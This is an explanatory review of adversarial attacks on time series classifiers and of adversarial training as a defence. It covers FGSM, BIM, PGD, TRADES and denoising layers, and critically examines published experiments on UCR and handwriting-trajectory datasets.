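# Adversarial Training of Time Series Classifiers: Methods and Evidence on Robustness

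## Adversarial examples and how a classifier is trained on them

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. Neural networks have a well-documented weakness to very small, carefully chosen changes in an input, which can often make them give the wrong label. Adversarial training adds such altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Researchers first developed the method for image recognition and have since applied it to time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), the log of an engine sensor or a household's electricity use over a day.

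### Time series classifiers and altered inputs

A time series classifier assigns one of several labels to a time series. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) write a series of length T as X = [x₁, x₂, …, x_T] and treat the classifier as a function that turns those T numbers into a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. An ECG classifier might take the readings from one heartbeat and return 0.9 for "normal" and 0.1 for "abnormal". In FordA, a public dataset of car recordings, each series holds 500 measurements of engine noise, and the label indicates whether a certain symptom exists in a vehicle subsystem. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce a loss, which increases as the model gives the correct class a lower probability.

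An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. A heartbeat whose readings have each moved a little may look the same to a cardiologist while the classifier's output changes from "abnormal" to "normal". The usual limit on the change is ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ ε, where X is the original series, X′ is the altered series, ε is the perturbation budget, and the bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change at any single time step, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. How much change a budget allows depends on the norm. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets an attacker move all 500 points of a FordA series by 0.1 each, a change whose L2 size is about 2.2. With an L2 budget of 0.1, an attacker who spread the change evenly could move each point by only 0.0045.

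The budget and the norm are part of the threat model, which defines what the attacker knows and which changes they may make to the input. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss rises or falls as each input value changes. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

Experimenters then report two accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test series that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after a specified attack with a specified budget. On Ham, a dataset of spectrographs of Spanish and French dry-cured hams, the network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 21%. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label the attack changes, which must have been at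 least 59% on Ham.

### Three gradient attacks

Most of the experiments on time series use attacks that researchers designed for images. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so the attack shifts every time step by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack requires one backward pass through the network.

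Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation of why such a crude step works. If a score is a weighted sum of T inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the unfavourable direction changes the score by ε·m·T. The change in the score grows with T, while the L∞ size of the change to the input stays at ε. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the score changes by 0.5 for a series of 500 steps and by 0.024 for a series of 24 steps. Real networks are not linear, but the pattern shows up in time series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found networks trained on short series harder to fool, and on ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have 24 steps, both of their attacks needed an ε of 0.3 or more.

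A single step trusts the gradient at x to hold across the whole budget, which it may not. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x,  x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Clip pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, uses the same update but begins at a random point inside the budget:

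x⁽⁰⁾ = x + u, with each uₜ drawn at random from [−ε, ε]

An attacker can restart PGD from many random points and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues did this up to 100,000 times for single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from two small-image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) still uses FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD as the standard baselines for a new attack on time series.

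### The attacks reach time series

There was hardly any work on attacking time series classifiers before 2019. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues cited only one earlier paper, whose attack fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset. They applied the image attacks FGSM and BIM, almost unchanged, to a residual network (ResNet), then among the most accurate architectures for time series classification. They tested the attacks on the UCR archive, a public collection of single-channel time series classification datasets that had 85 datasets at the time and now has 128. With ε = 0.1, FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. The attacks had no effect only on DiatomSizeReduction, the smallest dataset, where the network's clean accuracy was already just 30%.

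The attacks also reduced accuracy on datasets with obvious practical uses. On FordA, accuracy fell by 57.9% under FGSM and 70.2% under BIM, so an attacker could in principle hide an engine fault. On Coffee, where the task is to tell cheap Robusta beans from more expensive Arabica by their spectrographs, FGSM reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%. Series altered to fool the ResNet also reduced the accuracy of a different architecture, a fully convolutional network, by 38.2% (FGSM) and 42.8% (BIM). An attacker without access to a model can therefore attack a substitute and hope the result transfers.

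Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked two classifiers on 42 UCR datasets of sensor readings, ECGs and similar signals, chosen because an attack on them could be a security concern. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares series by dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that lets one series stretch or compress in time to match another. It uses the allowed alignment with the smallest total of squared differences between matched points. The series (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are 1.41 apart in Euclidean distance, but their DTW distance is zero.

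A classifier of this kind has no gradients to exploit, so Karim and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate its outputs, trained a second network to alter series so that they fooled the imitator, and tried those series on the original classifier. They obtained adversarial examples on all 42 datasets, and found the most when they attacked a fully convolutional network directly. They recommended that developers add adversarial examples to their training data. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also listed retraining on such examples as one of the most straightforward defences. Neither group tested this defence in these papers.

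### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in the same terms, with the attacker inside the formula:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds, for the current weights, the allowed change δ that does the most harm to each example. The outer part fits the weights to those worst cases. If the outer minimum came out close to zero, then no change within the budget could produce a high loss on the data, whichever attack an adversary used. In practice nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer substitutes an attack. With PGD as the attack the loop runs as follows:

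1. Take a small batch of training series with their correct labels.
2. For each series, draw a random starting change δ within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, move δ by α in the direction of its sign, and clip δ back to [−ε, ε]. Do this N times.
4. Compute the loss on x + δ with the original label y, and update the weights to reduce it.
5. Go on to the next batch, and repeat over the whole dataset until training ends.

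Step 4 updates the weights as though δ were a fixed part of the data, although δ depends on those weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that at an exact worst-case δ, the gradient that ignores this dependence still gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The theorem assumes smooth functions and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for a network attacked by PGD, so the theorem supports the procedure without proving that it works, though their experiments on images suggest that it does.

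Many adversarial training methods also use clean data. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised α·(clean loss) + (1 − α)·(adversarial loss) with α = 0.5, where α is a mixing weight unrelated to the step size above. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, trained time series models on clean series together with adversarial examples generated with 40 steps of PGD.

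Step 3 takes most of the computation. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) points out that N attack steps make training roughly N times slower, and in Han's main experiment adversarial training took about 22 times as long as training the undefended model. A faster inner step can fail to make the network robust. When Wong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 with one-step FGSM examples that started from the unmodified input, it reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy against PGD. Starting the single step from a random point raised robust accuracy to 44.01%.

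### A case with four time steps

Suppose a linear model classifies a series of four time steps and chooses the correct class whenever the weighted sum of the values is positive. For x = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1) and weights w = (1, −2, 1, 1), the clean score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the model classifies the series correctly.

FGSM with ε = 0.2 moves every value by 0.2 against the sign of its weight, giving x′ = (0, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The score drops by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The new score is −0.2, so the label flips. FGSM is exact for a linear score, meaning that no other change within the L∞ budget lowers the score more.

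With w′ = (1, 0, 1, 0), the clean score is only 0.5. The attack can lower it by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, to 0.1, so the label does not change.

| Weights | Clean score | Score after FGSM, ε = 0.2 | Loss on clean series | Loss on attacked series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (1, −2, 1, 1) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| w′ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)). Ordinary training minimizes the loss on clean inputs, which is 0.37 for w and 0.47 for w′, so it selects w. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on attacked inputs, which is 0.80 for w and 0.64 for w′, so it selects w′. Training on an equal mix of the two losses also selects w′, whose mixed loss is 0.56, compared with 0.59 for w.

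Splitting the attacked score of w by time step shows why. The four steps contribute 0, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. At steps 2 and 4 the series has a magnitude of 0.1, which is less than the budget, so an attacker can reverse the evidence those steps give about the class. A weight placed there therefore lowers the attacked score. Adversarial training thus favors models that rely on evidence larger than ε and ignore the rest.

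The evidence that w′ ignores did help identify the class, however, and losing it reduces the clean margin from 0.8 to 0.5. Another series of the same class might carry its signal mainly at steps 2 and 4. For x = (−0.1, −0.3, 0, 0.2), w gives a score of 0.7 and w′ gives −0.1, so the more robust model misclassifies an unaltered series. Clean accuracy can fall in this way, and some later methods, such as TRADES, add a parameter that controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. A deep network can more easily be both accurate and robust than a weighted sum can. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

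### When the trainer computes the examples

The loop above recomputes the adversarial examples at every step using the current weights. A variant that needs less computation is to attack an already trained model once, add the resulting examples to the dataset, and train on the enlarged set in the ordinary way. The stored examples can be reused for any number of training runs. However, they target the weights of the original model and are not updated as the weights change during training.

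The four-step series shows how reusing stored examples can fail. Suppose the trainer stores x′ = (0, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the example that defeated w, and retraining produces w″ = (0, 0, 2, −2). The new model scores 0.4 on both the clean series and the stored example, so it appears unaffected by the attack. Running FGSM again on w″ itself lowers the score by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, to −0.4. Only a fresh attack, meaning one computed on the defended model itself, exposes this weakness. Robust accuracy measured on reused examples would count w″ as a success.

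Testing a defended model on adversarial examples made for the undefended model does not always overstate its robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed FGSM examples throughout training on MNIST and cut the error on fresh FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error on examples made for the undefended model was slightly higher, at 19.6%. This is possibly because the trained network's gradients had become a poor guide for a single-step attack, which made the fresh examples weaker. That would fit the collapse in accuracy that Wong and colleagues later saw under PGD.

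Fine-tuning starts from a model that already performs well on clean data, instead of from random weights, and continues training it for a while on adversarial examples. This suits a classifier already in use, or one with too little data for a long run from scratch. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, fine-tuned a sensor classifier used at the particle-physics laboratory CERN, where experts had labelled 1,689 instances. This raised robust accuracy by up to 18.6% with no loss of accuracy on clean data.

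### What differs from images

The formulas for attacking image classifiers also work for time series, but many of the assumptions behind them do not hold. A pixel in an ordinary image lies between 0 and 255, and the clipping rule of Kurakin and colleagues keeps each pixel within that range and within ε of its original value. A voltage or vibration reading has no natural limits. Researchers commonly rescale each series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that ε = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation.

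Rescaling creates another problem, which Fink and colleagues encountered with the CERN classifier. Its software normalises every window of data just before classification, so real windows always reach the network with a mean of zero. An attacker who works on the normalised values can add 0.1 to all of them, but no raw signal could produce the resulting input. If the constant were added to the raw signal instead, normalisation would remove it. An L∞ budget on the network's input can therefore allow changes that could never happen, and the resulting robustness figure may be misleading.

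Adversarial changes are also often easier to see in a time series than in an image. FGSM shifts each time step by exactly +ε or −ε, which turns a smooth curve into a sawtooth where the gradient's sign alternates and adds a step where the sign stays the same for a while. Such noise is hard to notice in a photograph of a street but stands out on the flat stretch between two heartbeats in an ECG. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, observe that many existing methods leave perceptible patterns such as square waves. According to *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025), people and detection software often spot anomalies more easily in time series than in other kinds of data. Someone who plots the series may therefore notice an attack that fools the classifier, and adversarial training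 on sawtooth changes alone gives the model no examples of smooth ones.

Training sets are also often tiny. In *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz (2020) counts 20 UCR datasets with 50 or fewer training series, the smallest of which has 16. Adversarial training aims for correct classification throughout a neighbourhood of each training series, but with only 16 series, most of the space that test series occupy may lie outside these neighbourhoods. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already fits its training data poorly.

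Finally, the altered series keeps its original label during training, on the assumption that a small change does not affect its true class. With images, anyone can check this by looking. Ismail Fawaz gives the example of a photographed house number, which is still recognizable as the same number after a slight rotation. Most time series can't be checked this way, and Karim and colleagues note that telling one class from another may take significant expertise. A person looking at an altered coffee spectrograph cannot tell whether the curve now belongs to Robusta or Arabica. If the perturbation budget is too large, some training examples will have the wrong labels, and the trainer has no easy way to find out which.

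## FGSM examples computed in advance: 54 UCR datasets

Ismail Fawaz et al. and Karim et al. had recommended adversarial training for time series but had not tried it. Rathore, Basak and colleagues were among the first to try it at scale, in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series* (2021), which they had presented at a neural-network conference in 2020. They used the version of the method that reuses stored examples, which takes less computation, and concluded that a network trained this way on FGSM examples withstands both FGSM and BIM. Their results support this conclusion on some datasets and contradict it on others.

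### One stored example per training series

Rathore and colleagues started from the trained ResNets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had published and kept the 54 UCR datasets with more than two classes. Each network has three residual blocks, each with three convolutional layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The next layer averages the result over time, and the last turns the averages into class probabilities. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.1 in the L∞ norm, as in the earlier attacks. BIM took ten steps of 0.05 each.

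The retraining went as follows:

1. Run FGSM once on the pretrained network for every training series, and store each altered series with its correct label.
2. Start the new model from the weights of the pretrained network.
3. In every batch, feed the model the original series together with their stored altered versions.
4. Continue for 1,500 epochs (passes through the training data), halving the learning rate, which starts at 0.0005, whenever the training loss has not improved for 50 epochs.

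Step 1 needs one attack per series for the whole run, compared with 1,500 if the examples were recomputed in every epoch. However, the stored examples are not updated as the model's weights change.

### Accuracy before and after

Average accuracy over the 54 datasets rose from 30.6% to 70.8% under FGSM and from 16.0% to 55.6% under BIM. The original networks averaged 80.2% on clean data. Accuracy rose on every dataset under BIM and on all but one under FGSM. Results varied widely between datasets, however, as this selection shows (all figures are percentages).

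| Dataset | Clean, original model | FGSM, before | BIM, before | FGSM, after | BIM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 93.5 | 73.2 | 32.0 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| ShapesAll | 91.7 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 73.7 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 83.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| Car | 93.3 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 25.0 |
| Adiac | 83.1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| OliveOil | 86.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 30.0 |
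| Meat | 98.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 6.7 |
| FaceFour | 95.5 | 70.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| DiatomSizeReduction | 30.1 | 30.1 | 3.9 | 92.2 | 89.9 |

On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, the retrained network lost only a few percentage points of accuracy under either attack. On Meat, a three-class dataset of food spectrographs, it was as accurate on FGSM-altered series as the original network had been on clean ones, but BIM still reduced its accuracy to 6.7%, far below chance.

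### Where BIM still gets through

The conclusion that FGSM training also defends against BIM requires accuracy under the two attacks, shown in the two right-hand columns, to be close. On 20 of the 54 datasets, accuracy under BIM is less than 5 points below accuracy under FGSM. On 18 more the gap is between 5 and 20 points, and on the remaining 16 it exceeds 20 points, though only slightly for StarLightCurves and one of the fetal ECG sets (both 20.1). The gap is widest on Meat (91.6 points), OliveOil (60) and Adiac (52.9).

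On 14 datasets, the retrained network's accuracy under BIM was less than half of the original network's clean accuracy. Rathore and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with a chart for ECG5000, where the gap is 4.1 points, but that dataset represents only the 20 good cases. It would be more accurate to conclude that FGSM training always helped against BIM but often not enough.

The reason lies in how little of the allowed region FGSM examples cover. For a series of 500 steps, an L∞ budget allows any point in a box with 500 dimensions. FGSM picks one corner of that box, and training then asks for the right label at two places, the clean series and that corner. Nothing in the training data constrains the network anywhere else. Suppose that, as the noise δ grows from 0 to 0.1 along the FGSM direction, the retrained network's score for the correct class follows

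s(δ) = 160(δ − 0.05)² − 0.2

The score is 0.2 at both δ = 0 and δ = 0.1, so the network is right at both points it trained on. At δ = 0.05 the score is −0.2, which is a misclassification. FGSM follows the downward slope at δ = 0 but moves the full 0.1, past the misclassified region. BIM moves by 0.05 to the minimum and stays there because the slope is zero.

Experiments on images have found similar dips. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR10 with FGSM examples and measured its accuracy on images perturbed by different fractions of the FGSM step. After catastrophic overfitting, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the step and rose again at larger fractions.

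Training against a one-step attack can leave a network almost unprotected against a many-step one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on the large image collection ImageNet with a one-step attack closely related to FGSM. With the largest budget they tried, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under a many-step version, compared with 0.7% for a network with no defence.

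These image networks could fail in an additional way because their trainers recomputed the adversarial examples at every step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that such a network can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface so sharply around each input that a single gradient step produces weak examples. In the second case, the network is still vulnerable to any attack that does not rely on that one gradient.

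Wong and colleagues named the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch while the network still resisted FGSM. Pan also found that moving from the robust weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so minimizing that loss did almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

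Rathore and colleagues stored the training examples before retraining began, so the retrained networks could not have weakened them. Tramèr and colleagues recommend training on examples from other, fixed networks for this reason. The more likely cause of the 16 large gaps is therefore that the stored examples don't cover the space between and around them.

### FaceFour, DiatomSizeReduction and the missing clean accuracies

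FaceFour is the only dataset where accuracy under FGSM fell after retraining, from 70.5% to 54.5%. Accuracy under BIM rose to the same 54.5%. Two attacks of different strength would not normally lower accuracy by the same amount, so probably neither had much effect on the retrained network. It may misclassify about 45% of FaceFour series whether or not they are altered, while the original network misclassified 4.5% of the unaltered series.

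The retrained network's clean accuracy would settle the question, but Rathore and colleagues leave it out of their table for FaceFour and the other 53 datasets. On Lighting7, the original network scored 78.1% on clean data and the retrained one scored 39.7% under FGSM, so it is also unclear how much of that difference comes from the attack and how much from the retraining. This matters for deciding whether to use the defence, because a classifier will classify unaltered series far more often than altered ones.

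The gain on DiatomSizeReduction overstates the benefit of adversarial training. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 30.1% to 92.2%, one of the largest gains in the table, but the original network already performed poorly without an attack because it had overfitted to its 16 training series.

Adding training data is enough to fix this network's low accuracy. *Data augmentation using synthetic data for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) added artificial series, made by averaging real ones under dynamic time warping, and raised the same architecture's accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction from 30% to 96%. A nearest-neighbour classifier gets 97%. The augmentation made no significant difference over the whole archive, so DiatomSizeReduction is an unusual case, and its gain after adversarial training may have little to do with robustness.

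On 13 datasets, including DiatomSizeReduction, the retrained network was more accurate on FGSM-altered series than the original had been on clean ones. Retraining may have improved these networks in general, as extra data often does when the training set is small. A less welcome possibility is that they learned to infer the label from the noise, which FGSM computes from the correct label in a simple and predictable way. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They found it on ImageNet, where accuracy on altered images rose well above accuracy on clean ones, but the effect vanished under many-step attacks.

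Results on the 13 datasets fit both explanations. On four of them (ChlorineConcentration, DiatomSizeReduction, DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup and MiddlePhalanxTW), accuracy under BIM also stays above the old clean accuracy, which points to a real improvement. On the other nine, it falls below. On OliveOil, for example, accuracy drops from 90% under FGSM to 30% under BIM, against an old clean accuracy of 86.7%. Leaking could account for part of this drop, but many-step attacks are stronger than one-step attacks, which would produce the same pattern without any leaking.

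### Training at one budget, testing at another

Rathore and colleagues also varied ε on ECG5000. They report that a network trained at one budget had "impressive defense" against attacks at smaller budgets, which they attribute to smaller attacks being weaker. That is usually true, but in their own tests on Car, accuracy fell with increasing ε only up to a point, then levelled off or rose slightly.

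A network that withstands every change of at most 0.1 per time step also withstands every change of at most 0.05, because the larger budget includes the smaller one. FGSM training at 0.1 does not produce such a network. It covers only one corner of the box of allowed changes, and the box for 0.05 does not contain that corner.

Evidence from other data is mixed at best on whether training at a large ε protects against smaller ones. The drop at 20% of the FGSM step in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments is a counterexample. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only to that ε. They recommended drawing a new ε at random for each training example, and a network trained that way kept between 73.5% and 74.5% accuracy under the one-step attack at every ε they tested.

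*Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) tested several training budgets on brain recordings (EEG), which are closer to heartbeats. Raising the budget improved accuracy under large attacks and often reduced it under small ones. The ECG5000 result may well be right for that dataset, but one dataset with a small gap between FGSM and BIM is weak evidence for a general rule.

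The ECG5000 test may also have been easy. The direction of FGSM noise does not depend on ε, so for a given network the example at ε = 0.05 is exactly halfway between the clean series and the example at ε = 0.1. If the test examples came from the original network, as the stored training examples did, the retrained network only had to correctly classify series halfway between two kinds it had been trained on.

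### One noise pattern for a whole dataset

The attacks described so far compute new noise for each series. Rathore and colleagues also built universal perturbations, single noise patterns that fool the network on most series of a dataset. Their algorithm goes through the training series one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't fool the network on a series, the algorithm adds the smallest step that changes the network's prediction, then clips the pattern to the noise budget. These patterns lowered accuracy on 45 of the 54 datasets. On Fish, fewer than 10% of the training series were enough to build a pattern that fooled the network on 70% of test series. A later attack, *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022), works on speech no matter when the noise starts. Rathore and colleagues do not report testing their retrained networks against universal noise, and leave training on it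 to future work.

### Which network the test attacks targeted

An average gain of 40 points under BIM is hard to reconcile with the result for the ImageNet network, which gained less than one point under a comparable attack. Time series may be easier to defend than photographs. The difference could also come from how the test attacks were computed, which Rathore and colleagues do not explain clearly. They write: "In all relevant experiments we have directly used the original pretrained model", and add that its purpose was "to generate the adversarial samples".

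The sentence opens their account of retraining, so it may refer only to the stored training examples. Read literally, though, "all relevant experiments" includes the tests, and the FGSM and BIM examples in the last two columns of the table would then target the old network. They never mention running an attack on the retrained network.

The results on DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup weakly support the literal reading. The retrained network scores 93.5% under BIM and 90.5% under FGSM, so the ten-step attack did less damage than the single-step one. This seldom happens when both attacks use the network's own gradients, but it can easily happen when they target a different network. However, a network with misleading gradients could produce the same result.

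If the literal reading is correct, the columns before retraining are for an attacker who knows the network under attack, while those after retraining are for one who knows only the earlier network. Attacks of the second kind usually make a defence look stronger than it is. The average of 55.6% under BIM would then be weak evidence about a white-box attack, which would probably do more damage. The bad results would also look worse, since noise computed against the old Meat network would still fool the new one on more than nine series out of ten.

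The gains would still have some value under that reading. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published their trained networks online, so an attacker could realistically download one and use it to attack someone's retrained copy. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on examples from fixed networks gave strong protection against such transferred attacks on ImageNet. However, they used several source networks and added new examples generated from the network being trained, while Rathore and colleagues used a single source network.

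*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) leaves the same question open. Galib and Bashyal retrained seven kinds of network on an EEG dataset that records whether a person's eyes are open or closed, once for each of three attacks, and scored the new models on "the original perturbed testing data". Their best network on clean data, an LSTM (a recurrent model), had an accuracy of 82.46%. FGSM cut this to 58.54%, and retraining on FGSM examples brought it back to 81.28%. Under PGD, accuracy was 62.43% before retraining and 65.13% after. If "original" means examples made for the old network, the FGSM result shows that the new LSTM can handle noise computed for the old one, and the PGD result shows that retraining does not always achieve even that.

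## PGD examples recomputed during training: handwriting trajectories

Siddiqui, Dengel and Ahmed (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Time-Series Data*, avoided the two main weaknesses of Rathore and colleagues' experiment. They trained on PGD examples recomputed as the network's weights changed, and they aimed every test attack at the defended network itself. Three of their five attacks use no gradients, so misleading gradients could not have weakened those three. The defended networks were more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks, and PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points. These results come from a single dataset, and the paper shows robust accuracy only as curves.

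### Pen movements with a budget of 0.3

The Character Trajectories dataset contains 2,858 recordings of handwritten characters from 20 classes. A Wacom tablet sampled the pen 200 times a second, recording its horizontal position, vertical position and tip force. The published signals are differentiated and smoothed, so each value is the rate of change of one of these quantities. Every series has 206 time steps in three channels, or 618 numbers. Siddiqui and colleagues trained on 1,383 series, about 69 per class, and kept 606 for validation and 869 for testing.

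They normalised the data to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and trained the defended networks with an L∞ budget of 0.3, three times the budget Rathore and colleagues used on the UCR archive.

An L∞ budget limits the change to each speed value, but these changes add up over time. Raising every horizontal speed by 0.3 is within the budget, but over 206 steps it moves the end of the stroke by about 62, in units where an ordinary step is around 1. A character redrawn from the altered series would be stretched sideways. Gradient attacks seldom push every value in the same direction, so most altered characters are probably still legible, but Siddiqui and colleagues do not report checking this.

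### PGD training and TRADES

Siddiqui and colleagues' PGD adversarial training follows the loop that Mądry and colleagues made standard, but their printed formula uses the model's own prediction instead of the correct label. This is probably a mistake, or the formula describes only how they computed the attack. A network trained only to match its own predictions would never learn the classes, and theirs reached 99.13% accuracy on its training data.

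Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a different loss, called TRADES:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

f(x) is the list of class probabilities the network returns for x, and L is the ordinary loss on the unaltered series. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. The first term rewards correct predictions on clean data. The second penalises the network when a small change to the input changes its output, whether or not the output was correct.

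The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean series and 0.4 on the altered one, in a two-class problem. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.55. With 1/λ = 0.1, the penalty adds only 0.06, so training will mostly improve the prediction on the clean series. With 1/λ = 10, it adds 5.5, so training will mostly bring the two outputs closer together.

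PGD can't start its search for the inner maximum at the clean series, because the divergence there is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from a tiny random displacement of the series. They also point out that the second term doesn't use the label, so a trainer can compute it on unlabelled data.

### A denoising layer inside the network

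In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that small changes to an image cause noise in its feature maps (the outputs of a network's internal layers). They inserted layers that smooth those maps and trained the whole network adversarially. Their entry won a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers on an ImageNet-like test set.

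Siddiqui and colleagues put such a layer before every pooling layer of their networks. It uses non-local means, which replaces the features at time step i with a weighted average of the features at all time steps:

yᵢ = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ / Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The weight f(xᵢ, xⱼ) is large when the features at steps i and j are similar. If the layer averages k similar steps with equal weight, independent noise shrinks by a factor of √k. An attacker's noise is not independent from step to step, so training has to teach the layer which steps to combine. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that denoising may remove information relevant to classification along with the perturbation. This is a real risk for a short pen stroke where a small hook separates one character from another.

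### Five attacks on each network

Siddiqui and colleagues used FGSM and PGD as their white-box tests. They ran FGSM with 100 random restarts and kept the most damaging result. They ran PGD from 10 random starting points with 100 steps each, for a total of 1,000 gradient computations per series, compared with 10 in Rathore and colleagues' BIM attack. The PGD step size was 2ε/100, or 0.006 at ε = 0.3, so 100 steps are just enough to move a value from one edge of its allowed range to the other.

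As a baseline, they drew 100 random noise vectors and kept the worst. The Boundary attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from a random input that the network assigns to a different class and moves towards the original series until it reaches the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. It then moves along the boundary to look for the point closest to the original.

SIMBA, the simple black-box attack, also uses the output probabilities. It tries +ε and −ε on every value in the series and keeps whichever change lowers the probability of the predicted class more. A series of 618 values needs at most 1,236 queries, far fewer than an image would, so Siddiqui and colleagues ran the attack on every point.

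They scored every test series, including those the network already misclassified, and computed the attacks from the correct labels. An attack that used the network's wrong prediction could push a misclassified series back into its correct class, which would make the network look more robust than it is.

The Boundary attack was a weak test of these networks because it minimises the L2 size of a change, while the defence concerns the L∞ size. A change of 0.5 to a single value is small in L2 but exceeds the L∞ budget of 0.3. Siddiqui and colleagues discarded every result over that budget, which counted each one as a success for the defence, and they acknowledge that the attack often did poorly for this reason.

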